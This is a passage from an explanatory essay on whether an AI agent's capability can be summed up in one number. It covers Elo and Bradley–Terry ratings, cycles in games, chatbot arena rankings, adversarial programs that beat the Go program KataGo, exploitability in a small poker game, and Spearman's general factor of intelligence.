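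Some of the same researchers later returned to a single number per agent in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*. Their method searches for ratings whose order disagrees with the task rankings as little as possible. In the pentathlon, the best order is C, A, B, which gets 5 of the 15 pairwise comparisons wrong. The number of mistakes is hard to minimize directly, because a tiny change in a rating usually leaves it the same and occasionally changes it by a whole unit. The method replaces the count with a smooth curve, so that a computer can improve the ratings in small steps. The researchers prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, it gets the highest rating.

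They also tested the method on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, among 52,958 human players. Its rankings matched the results of held-out games better than Elo's did. This is good evidence that one number can be useful within a game. But the ratings are meant only to put players in order, so at best they support the weak claim about prediction, not the strong one. The ratings also can't remove a cycle. In the example of fishing, climbing and weaving, three different orders tie for the fewest mistakes, with 4 wrong out of 9, and each puts a different agent first.

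### Measurements on different scales

Voting ignores how much better one agent is than another, which seems wasteful when some tasks provide that information. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, the philosophers Hedden and Nebel (2024) ask whether we can combine measurements that carry different amounts of information. The question arises for any concept with several dimensions, such as democracy or biodiversity. Weight is on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say one load is twice as heavy as another. A utility function, like temperature in Celsius, is on an interval scale, and a preference ordering is on an ordinal scale.

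We could treat every dimension as only a ranking, but that discards information. Or we could invent distances between the ranks, such as by counting how many rivals each agent beats, but those distances would be arbitrary. The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that several plausible requirements for combining scales of different types can't all be met at once. If her requirements are right, there may be no such thing as being more capable overall, only in particular respects.

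Hedden and Nebel reject that conclusion. They argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of what measurement is and how it limits the ways we can combine dimensions. They defend the possibility of overall comparisons but doubt that any one method suits every concept.

Even measurements on the same type of scale can be hard to combine. Suppose A can walk 3 kilometres carrying 10 kilograms, and B can walk 2 kilometres carrying 12. If we add the numbers, B leads by 14 to 13. If we measure the distance in metres, A leads by 3,010 to 2,012. The order depends on the choice of unit, so we can't learn anything about the agents from it. We can keep the order the same by stating how many kilograms a kilometre is worth and converting that rate whenever the unit changes, but somebody has to choose the rate.

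This difficulty underlies Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary. To build a score, they say, we would have to divide the cognitive landscape into types of task, weight each type, measure performance and combine the results. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different number. How we divide the tasks can change which agent scores higher, even if the agents stay the same and every task has equal weight. In the navigation example, A leads by 0.55 to 0.5 with equal weights. If we split repairs into repairing boats and repairing tools, and each agent is equally good at both kinds, B leads by 0.57 to 0.43.

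They add that the tasks we usually choose favour us. Humans would achieve very little in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we can't sense electric fields in water. A dolphin that judged us by how well we manage in the sea would be as unfair as a person who called a self-driving car stupid for losing a chess tournament.

### Letting a purpose choose the weights

These objections are strong against a score meant for no particular purpose, but much weaker if we know what we want the agent for. Suppose a ferry company needs a navigator on 200 days a year and a repairer on 100, and success is worth the same on any day. The weights of 2/3 and 1/3 then come from the company's work, and A's score of 0.67 is the share of those days on which the company can expect A to succeed. The company should hire A, and a boatyard with the opposite needs should hire B. Neither choice is arbitrary. Splitting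 repairs into boat repairs and tool repairs would make no difference, because the 100 days would be divided between them.

Lanctot and colleagues' framework lets the evaluator decide how much each task counts. When majority voting gives no clear winner, Gordienko and colleagues suggest finding the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, then choosing within that group according to the application's priorities. In a collection of 80 datasets, majority voting gave a full ranking on 40 and a single best model on 21 more, and finding this group shortened the list on 18 of the remaining 19. So when evaluators have to apply their priorities, they often have only a few models to choose from.

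Even when the purpose is clear, an average may not be the right measure. A weighted average of success rates makes sense if each success adds the same amount of value, but not if the tenth success is worth less than the first. If the purpose is to beat a particular rival, the right weights depend on which tasks will decide the contest. Agent A might be likely to beat agent B at navigation but lose at repairs. An evaluator can't tell from their averages which task they will compete at, and the agents may be able to influence that choice.

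## When do win rates between agents fit on a single line?

For a single kind of contest, we can skip the separate tests and compute Elo ratings from games between the agents. Whether the ratings can predict future games depends on how the win rates of different pairs of agents relate to each other.

### What the Elo formula assumes

The formula is easiest to understand in terms of odds. If A wins three games for every one that B wins, the odds are 3 to 1. In Elo's model,

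odds of A beating B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) / 400)

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Statisticians know the same model as Bradley–Terry, after a paper from 1952. In that version each player has a strength, and A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the two players' combined strength. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength on a stretched scale.

Gaps between ratings add, so the odds of winning must multiply. If A is a 2 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 3 to 1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6 to 1 favourite over C. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so this is the same as assuming that the log-odds of winning add along a chain of players. We can express log-odds in Elo points as 400 × log₁₀(odds), which is the rating lead that would produce the given win rate.

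Suppose player A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. The first two win rates correspond to rating leads of 35 and 14 points, so A should lead C by 49 points and beat C 57 per cent of the time. But a 90 per cent win rate requires a lead of 382 points. No three ratings can reproduce all these results, even though the results clearly rank A first, B second and C third.

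### Three conditions on win rates

The weakest useful condition rules out cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Additivity, which Elo assumes, requires the log-odds of A beating C to equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. Each condition implies the ones before it.

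| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Strictest condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52% | 40% | None, because C usually beats A |
| 55% | 95% | 55% | No cycles |
| 55% | 52% | 90% | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| 55% | 52% | 57% | Additivity |

If there are no cycles, some ranking puts the favourite higher in every pair, but Elo may not produce that ranking. The second row belongs to a family of examples from Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. A is a slight favourite against both B and C, while B is a heavy favourite against C. If everyone plays everyone equally often, B wins more games in total than A does. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number, so B gets the highest rating. For these win rates, Elo gives B a 61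 per cent chance of beating A, although A wins 55 per cent of their games.

If strong stochastic transitivity holds, the favourite in any pair does at least as well as the underdog against every other player, so the favourite also wins more in total over a full round of games. Elo then ranks the players correctly, so the higher-rated player in any pair is more likely to win. Predicting the odds from the gap in ratings requires additivity as well. Without additivity, choosing a better formula than Elo's isn't always enough. Bertrand and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Wainwright that some tables of win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but still fit poorly with standard models that give each player one number.

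### Are real games additive?

As their title suggests, Bertrand and colleagues think that real games mostly have a consistent order but that Elo gets the distances wrong. They propose giving each player a second number, which they call consistency:

log-odds of A beating B = A's consistency × B's consistency × (A's strength − B's strength)

The less consistent a player is, the less reliably it beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones, so its win rates are all closer to 50 per cent. If every player has a consistency of 1, the model is the Elo formula. The example with win rates of 55, 52 and 90 per cent fits exactly if A and C have a consistency of 1 and B has about 0.13. B's strength is then 273 points below A's and 109 points above C's, but its low consistency makes both pairings nearly even.

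They tried this on more than 4.7 million chess games from the website Lichess and more than 1.7 million games of StarCraft, a computer strategy game. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, every player's consistency was positive, so according to the model, ranking the players by strength is enough to identify the favourite in every pair. StarCraft players fit a single ranking less well, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. They conclude that both games are transitive, and chess more so.

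However, "transitive" here doesn't mean free of cycles. Any table of results breaks up into components that each have the form of the formula above, except that consistency may also be negative, which allows a component to be a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one component can be a ranking, and they call a game transitive if its largest component is a ranking, even if smaller ones are cycles. The chess games were also between strong players, one rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200.

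The claim that real games are not additive has weaker support from human play. When Bertrand and colleagues hid some of the StarCraft results and predicted them from the rest, the second number could improve only slightly on Elo's predictions, and only after they added a penalty that kept consistency close to 1. The improvement was clearer in games between computer programs, and clearest in games with many cycles, such as Colonel Blotto.

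### Splitting results into ratings and a remainder

Balduzzi and colleagues split the log-odds of one player beating another into two parts. The first is the difference between the two players' ratings, where a player's rating is its average log-odds against everyone in the pool, counting zero against itself. The second, the cyclic part, is what the ratings can't explain.

In our example, A's log-odds are 0 points against itself, 35 against B and 382 against C, so A's rating is their average, 139. B's rating is −7 and C's is −132.

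| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds in points | Rating gap | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 35 | 146 | −111 |
| B over C | 52% | 14 | 125 | −111 |
| A over C | 90% | 382 | 271 | +111 |

The cyclic part has the pattern of rock-paper-scissors, because it favours A over C, C over B and B over A, each by 111 points. Without it, the ratings predict that A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 67 per cent of the time and A beats C 83 per cent of the time. (Elo ratings match total wins instead of averaging log-odds, so they differ slightly and predict 67, 64 and 78 per cent.)

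The cyclic part is large here, but the agents do not beat each other in a cycle. A cycle appears only when the cyclic part outweighs the gaps between ratings. If the cyclic part were 150 points instead of 111, B would usually beat A, C would usually beat B, and A would still usually beat C.

A quick test for additivity is to add up the log-odds around a loop of three players. Elo can reproduce every win rate only if every such loop sums to zero. The loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 35 + 14 − 382 = −333 points, a third of which is the −111 in the table.

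Rock-paper-scissors is at the other extreme. A win that is certain has infinite log-odds, so we assume that each winning move wins only 99 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 798 points. Rock's average lead is then (0 + 798 − 798)/3 = 0, and so are the averages for paper and scissors. The ratings are therefore all zero, and the cyclic part accounts for every lead. Elo predicts a 50 per cent chance in every pairing, although one move wins 99 per cent of the time whenever the two moves differ.

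### Multidimensional Elo

Rating each player on several skills can represent a cycle only if the value of those skills depends on the opponent. If we predict results by giving each skill a fixed weight and adding up, every player still ends up with one total, and the prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this is the same as Elo.

Their multidimensional Elo does this by giving each player a position on a flat map, with coordinates x and y, as well as a rating:

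log-odds of A beating B = A's rating − B's rating + (A's x × B's y − A's y × B's x)

The term in brackets depends on the angle between the two players as seen from the centre of the map. A player gains against opponents less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and loses by the same amount against those less than half a turn clockwise. Players farther from the centre gain and lose more. We can reproduce our example by putting A, C and B at equal distances from the centre, each a third of a turn anticlockwise from the one before. At the right distance, A gains 111 points against C, C gains 111 against B, and B gains 111 against A.

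One map can't represent every pattern of results, but more maps give a closer approximation. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the one-map version on seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Zen and two of the AlphaGo variants beat each other in a cycle. One of these variants used a value network, which evaluates positions, and the other used a policy network, which chooses moves.

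| Result | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo gets all three right. This shows that cycles can occur among serious programs. But a model with three numbers per program should fit more closely than a model with one, so a better test is to predict results that the model hasn't seen.

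Bertrand and colleagues ran such a test on artificial games with a known mixture of Elo and cyclic results, hiding a fifth of the pairings. In an even mixture, Elo's predictions were typically off by about 19 percentage points. Multidimensional Elo with one map did hardly any better, though it was probably at a disadvantage because they fitted it to win rates instead of log-odds. Their own method, using four numbers per player, was off by only about 5 points. However, extra numbers made predictions worse in games with purely random results. They also didn't improve predictions on Connect Four, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why. Models that allow cycles have had much less attention than Elo and its relatives, according to *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025).

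### The spinning top

How much the cyclic part matters may depend on how good the players are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) hypothesizes that the games people enjoy share a common shape. If a game's strategies are stacked from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, and each level's width is the number of cycles among its strategies, the result should look like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

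One argument is that people wouldn't keep playing a game that didn't reward practice, so some strategies must be stronger overall than others. A good game also has room for different styles. One chess opening may do well against a second and badly against a third without being better overall. Style matters less among the strongest players, who have fewer weaknesses for a rival to exploit. It also matters less among the weakest, because few strategies lose to everything else, and those that do are mostly trying to lose.

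The middle can contain a huge number of strategies that beat one another in a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this with strategies that use their early moves as a code. In Go, each player can place stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identifying number of about 1,000 bits, while leaving the game open. Each strategy then reads its opponent's number, looks up which of them is supposed to win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. This allows any pattern of results, including a single cycle through 2^1000 strategies. Noughts and crosses has room for only 47 such strategies. The proof covers possible strategies, but nobody plays like this, so it doesn't show how common cycles are among the opponents an agent is likely to meet.

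They looked for the shape in results from nine games: noughts and crosses, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For each game except StarCraft II, they created about 1,000 programs by varying how far ahead each one searched and how it made random choices. Some of the programs were designed to lose.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measured cycles by sorting programs into clusters. The top cluster contains the programs in a mixture that no single program can beat on average. Removing those programs and repeating the process gives the next cluster, and so on until no programs are left. If a single ranking predicts every winner, each cluster contains one program, while rock, paper and scissors all belong to the same cluster. In all nine games, the clusters were largest in the middle and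 smaller towards the top and bottom.

The boards were tiny. The StarCraft data came from 900 agents that DeepMind produced while training AlphaStar, which trained new agents to beat earlier ones. The earliest agents lost to nearly all the others because later agents had practised against them, so the narrow bottom partly reflects the training method.

Games that theorists invented for study often have a different shape. In Colonel Blotto with 10 units and 5 fields, the clusters keep growing as the strategies get stronger, because a good player has to mix many ways of dividing the same units. A simplified form of poker behaves similarly. Czarnecki and colleagues studied games that people play for fun, but a war or a dispute over a spring may be more like Blotto.

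### Cycles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over a billion game records from Lichess and another chess server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as a single player. They computed clusters as Czarnecki and colleagues had, and counted the cycles of three that passed through each band. In every year they examined, both measures peaked between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 and fell on either side.

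This is suggestive, but each band contains many people with different styles, so a cycle among bands doesn't show that any three players beat each other in a cycle. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's own prediction, which can't produce a cycle by itself. Such gaps are more likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are fewer players. The peak also coincides with the ratings most players have, so the bulge might partly reflect having more data there. Neighbouring bands are also nearly equal in skill, so a little luck can reverse which one comes out ahead.

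*JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, reports the same shape in more than 10,000 human games, with the most cycles in the middle of the ratings. The orderly results that Bertrand and colleagues found in chess also fit the hypothesis, because their players were all near the top.

In a game of skill, a large gap in ratings predicts the winner, but a small one may not. In our example, the higher-rated agent is the favourite whenever the gap is over 111 points, because the cyclic part can't outweigh a gap that large. Among agents of middling skill, where the cyclic part is often larger, a forecaster should want a bigger gap before trusting the ratings. This rule assumes that the opponents are ordinary players of the game, so it doesn't cover a program built to attack one particular Go program's weakness.

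### How clones distort ratings

An agent's rating also depends on which other agents are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time. All three have a rating of zero. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of C raises B's average log-odds, because B now has two opponents it beats, and lowers A's, because A now has two that beat it. In Elo points, B rises to about 200 and A falls to about −200. This 400-point gap implies a 91 per cent chance that B beats A, although A still beats B 99 per cent of the time. Ratings that match total wins, as Elo's do, are less extreme but still give B a 74 per cent chance of beating A.

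A plain average gives every entry in the pool equal weight, so entering C twice doubles C's influence even though nobody's play has changed. If the log-odds were additive, each copy would shift every player's average by the same amount and leave the gaps between players unchanged. Clones distort the gaps only when the log-odds have a cyclic part.

To solve this problem, Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which rates players by their results against a mixture of players that nobody can beat on average. In the example, the mixture is one third A, one third B and one sixth each of the two copies of C, so the copies share the weight that C had alone. Every player's rating stays at zero. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes the method as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, a voting rule that uses chance, generalised to count the size of a win. Nash averaging protects the ratings from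 clones, but it doesn't help predict the game between A and B, because it gives them equal ratings even though one nearly always beats the other. The mixture can also change abruptly after a small change in the results.

Redundant tasks can also distort Elo ratings. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added redundant questions chosen to hurt the top-ranked language model, and the model's Elo rating fell below those of several rivals. Ratings based on an equilibrium, as in Nash averaging, did not change. Without those questions, the two methods mostly agreed, with a few models one or two places higher or lower.

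### Language models

Language models are a useful test case because people compare them in pairs on a huge scale. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, gives each model a Bradley–Terry score. These votes aren't quite contests, since neither model can interfere with the other. Voters with different tastes can still produce a cycle, just as different tasks can. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analysed one collection of these votes. Voters preferred GPT-4 to each of the other selected models, but the models did not form a consistent order overall.

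Cycles seem to be rarer when the models compete more directly. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) had 11 models debate the answers to exam questions. The stronger model typically won 70 to 90 per cent of the debates, and cycles were rare. However, the models ranged from the small Mistral 7B to the much stronger DeepSeek V3, so many pairs differed greatly in strength. We would expect a single ranking to work for such pairs.

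Small score gaps are less reliable, even without cycles. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change which models rank at the top. When a language model is the judge, it can introduce cycles itself. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends comparing every model with every other, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single opponent.

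The largest recent study of the Arena, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), used 1.8 million votes to test whether scores predict the odds of winning as well as the order of the models. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, and votes between different models from the same company were 1.12 times as decisive. The paper's proposed explanation is that voters judge nearly identical models only on the few details that differ. If one version is slightly better in ways that voters notice, it wins more often than its small lead in the scores suggests.

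Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, but it about halved the error in the odds between related models on votes the researchers had held back. For newly released models, the same correction improved head-to-head odds by too little for their test to confirm. For these models, a single score is a fairly good guide to which one voters will prefer, but a less reliable guide to how often they will prefer it, especially when a company compares its new version with the old one.

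## Can a weak agent beat a much higher-rated one?

Under Elo's formula, a player rated 400 points below their opponent should still win about one game in eleven. But a weak agent can beat a much stronger one nearly every time, and the clearest example comes from the board game Go.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by using a neural network and searching through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

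Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. They froze their copy of KataGo so that it could not learn from the games. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It trained on about a million games, against KataGo's 57 million, and used about 14 per cent as much computing power.

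An earlier adversary had found a cheaper trick. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule against early passing and trained the new adversary against the protected version. (The rule created a weakness of its own, because passing is sometimes the right move, and yet another adversary learned to set up those situations.) The new adversary also beat KataGo without the rule:

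| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it examines a few hundred positions per move. Examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary wins by placing a small group of stones, getting KataGo to surround it with a ring, and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it's too late. Its estimate of its chances typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the ring is captured. More search helps, but when Wang and colleagues let KataGo examine a billion continuations in each of five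 positions it had misplayed, it still chose a losing move every time.

### From KataGo to a novice and back

The adversary plays badly against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. So the adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats.

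No set of ratings can fit this cycle. A 97 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with an eighth of the search it used in those games, when the best human was rated 3,845. To account for its wins against KataGo, the adversary would need a rating above 5,100, although a novice can beat it. In an ordinary pool of players its rating would be very low, which would fairly summarise its results against everyone except KataGo. The cycle includes the strongest public program, although the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles near the top of a game.

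People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games, and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against a KataGo bot run by somebody else on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start and a large enough advantage that a professional would practically never lose with it.

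### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings of stones. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except when KataGo searched very little. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

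In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and the adversary against each other for nine rounds, so that KataGo met a new attack each round. In the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against every version.

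| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attack's win rate | Computing power for the attack, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
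| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the attacks in the table use rings. Another adversary, not in the table, found a new weakness in the December 2023 version. It got the program to give away two stones needlessly and won 91 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. The transformer's last figure looks odd because Tseng and colleagues trained that program only briefly, and because the attack's total includes the training of the original adversary. Their result makes it unlikely that KataGo's type of network causes the weakness to rings. They suspect self-play, since an agent that plays only itself may never have to learn what happens to a ring.

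After nine rounds of repairs, KataGo beat every earlier adversary in the series. One newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions but only 4 per cent at 4,096. But the variations hardly matter to a human. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against the attacks virtually every time, and can defeat rings by capturing the group inside. KataGo seems to have learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general idea.

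Training a defence against a known attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks to practise against took 18 times as much. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that could help, because it doesn't need to train an opponent to look for situations an agent handles badly. However, such a situation is only a danger if some opponent can bring it about.

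### Where matters stand in 2026

Later networks are stronger, but it's hard to tell whether a new adversary could beat them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines a transformer with KataGo's design, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable. In an April 2025 entry on its *Extra Networks* page, the KataGo project acknowledges that neural networks for Go are weak with very large groups and in races to capture, both of which matter in a ring attack. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and the Go analysis company AI Sensei says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer also played at a professional level, and it still lost to ring attacks.

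In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months, and that he won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights. Before the match he called beating AI in an even game "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). So the best human needed a head start of two stones to win by playing well, whereas Pelrine had given away nine and won with a trick. (Pelrine's opponent was an older version without the repairs, so the comparison is rough.)

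### Exploitability

An average win rate measures how an agent does against a typical opponent. Exploitability measures its worst case, which is the most that an opponent tailored to the agent could gain compared with what that opponent could get against perfect play.

A small poker game shows the difference. Ann and Ben each put $1 in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to beat Ben's card or lose to it, and only she sees it. She can show it immediately, and the better card wins the pot, or she can bet another $2. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose the pot, or call by adding $2, and then the better card wins the pot. Ann always bets with a winning card. Her average profit per hand depends on how often she bluffs by betting with a losing one.

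| With a losing card, Ann bluffs | Ben always folds | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $1 |
| Half the time | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Always | $1 | $0 |

If Ann bluffs half the time, she makes $0.50 a hand whether Ben folds or calls, so she makes the same if he mixes the two. She can't guarantee more, because Ben can hold her to $0.50 by calling half of her bets. Bluffing half the time therefore has an exploitability of zero. Always bluffing has an exploitability of $0.50, because an opponent who knows about it can call every time and reduce her profit to zero.

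Now suppose that nine players in ten always fold and the tenth always calls. Always bluffing makes $0.90 a hand on average, and bluffing half the time makes $0.50. Ranking players by average winnings would put the constant bluffer first, although she is easier to exploit than the player who bluffs half the time.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, because the game has about 10^172 possible positions. A winning adversary gives a lower limit on exploitability, since a better adversary might exist. A perfect player who took each colour equally often would win at least half of its games against anyone. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, it won about 3 per cent of its games against the adversary, about 47 percentage points short of that guarantee. The largest possible shortfall is 50 points, about what we would expect from a beginner. By this measure, the strongest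 public program was hardly better than a novice, which suggests that exploitability would make a poor capability score too.

To separate the two better, Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much computing power it takes to train an opponent that wins. Training an opponent to beat a beginner takes little computing power, while training the original adversary took the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor.

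### Playing the equilibrium or the opponent

Ann's strategy of bluffing half the time is part of a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. If Ben could reduce her profit by playing differently, he would gain by doing so, and they would not be in equilibrium. So her strategy guarantees her the same average profit however he plays. If they swap seats after every hand, neither has an advantage, and a player who follows the equilibrium in both seats can't lose money on average, though she can still lose any particular hand. The argument fails with three players, because a change by Ben that costs Ann money might benefit the third player instead of Ben.

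Playing safely can mean winning less from a weak opponent. If Ben always folds, the equilibrium strategy makes $0.50 a hand, while constant bluffing makes $1. To make the larger profit, a player has to guess Ben's habit correctly and stop bluffing before he notices. Equilibrium play suits a contest against an unknown or very clever opponent, but someone who takes more from each weak player may win a tournament full of them.

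Shin's match may show something similar in Go. The handicap gave him an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the last game, so KataGo could win only if he made mistakes. He said the program seemed "too perfect" and didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. A program built to exploit human players would presumably steer towards positions that humans find confusing. But this is one player's impression, and he lost the first game from a nearly certain win.

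Idealised forms of self-play lead to an equilibrium, which is why people hoped that programs trained this way would be hard to exploit. Wang and colleagues suggest trying to bring KataGo closer to an equilibrium with methods that researchers have used to beat professional poker players, or to approximate an equilibrium in the board game Stratego, whose tree of possible games is 10^175 times larger than Go's. Training against a varied population of opponents might also help, but it would take more computing power.

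### How far does the case generalise?

The adversary trained against KataGo and could consult its network about any position. Most agents never get such opportunities. Castaway B can't fight A for the spring a million times to learn A's habits, and A would change them if B tried. The adversary did far worse against two other very strong programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are still remarkable for a novice, since the best humans hardly ever beat these programs.

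But someone who understands a weakness may need much less access. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, even when the program examined 100,000 positions per move, and other people have used rings to beat several more programs. An attacker can practise on a public program and then use what it learned against a private one that shares the weakness.

Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. There are also reasons to expect them to be less vulnerable than other agents. Go has fixed rules and a limited set of moves each turn, and Go programs train against opponents that are trying to win. An agent in a less orderly environment has more ways to fail and may have had less practice against deliberate attack.

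Agents outside Go can also fail to adapt. A program that its owner updates once a year, or a guard who must follow a fixed routine, will make the same mistake each time an opponent exploits it. KataGo could lose to a ring repeatedly, whereas most people would start watching for rings after the first defeat. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the program update itself while an attacker is still learning. Ratings from ordinary games don't measure how quickly an agent learns from a defeat, but this speed could matter more than how well it usually plays when it faces an opponent built to exploit it.

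## Do an agent's abilities rise together, and does that predict who wins?

The adversary that beat KataGo had one exceptional skill and otherwise played like a novice. People's abilities are rarely so uneven. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, so someone with a large vocabulary also tends to be better than average at arithmetic and puzzles. If all agents were like this, we could use a few tests to predict a lot about how an agent would do on untested tasks, and how we weighted the tests would matter less.

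### The general factor in people

Spearman explained the correlations by a single quantity, g, which psychologists now call the general factor. If we put every test on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and do the same for g, his model is

score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test

The specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other. A test's loading is its correlation with g. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 have a correlation of 0.4. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that g accounts for.

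In people, the general factor, g, typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance across a set of tests. This is a lot for one number, but it leaves at least half unexplained. If g accounts for 45 per cent of the variance in a particular test (a loading of about 0.67), and both g and the scores follow bell curves, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher g would do better on the test about 73 per cent of the time. This would fall to about 63 per cent if their g differed by half a standard deviation, and rise to about 90 per cent if it differed by two.

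### Many small abilities

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Perhaps the mind has many small, independent abilities, and each test draws on some of them. Three are enough to show how this works:

| Test | What the score adds up |
|---|---|
| 1 | Memory and speed |
| 2 | Speed and care |
| 3 | Memory and care |

Each test draws on two of the three abilities, so any two tests share one. If the abilities vary equally and independently, the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. Spearman's model fits these correlations perfectly, with a loading of about 0.71 on each test and a general factor that accounts for half the variance, even though no ability contributes to all three tests. Similarly, if each test draws on a random 45 per cent of a very large number of abilities, the general factor accounts for about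 45 per cent of the variance.

We therefore can't tell from the correlations alone whether g is a real ability or a by-product of overlap. The distinction doesn't affect predictions of scores on more tests of the same kind, but it matters if one ability can change without the others. For example, someone who trained their memory would improve on tests 1 and 3, and an examiner who saw only those results would wrongly expect them to improve on test 2 as well.

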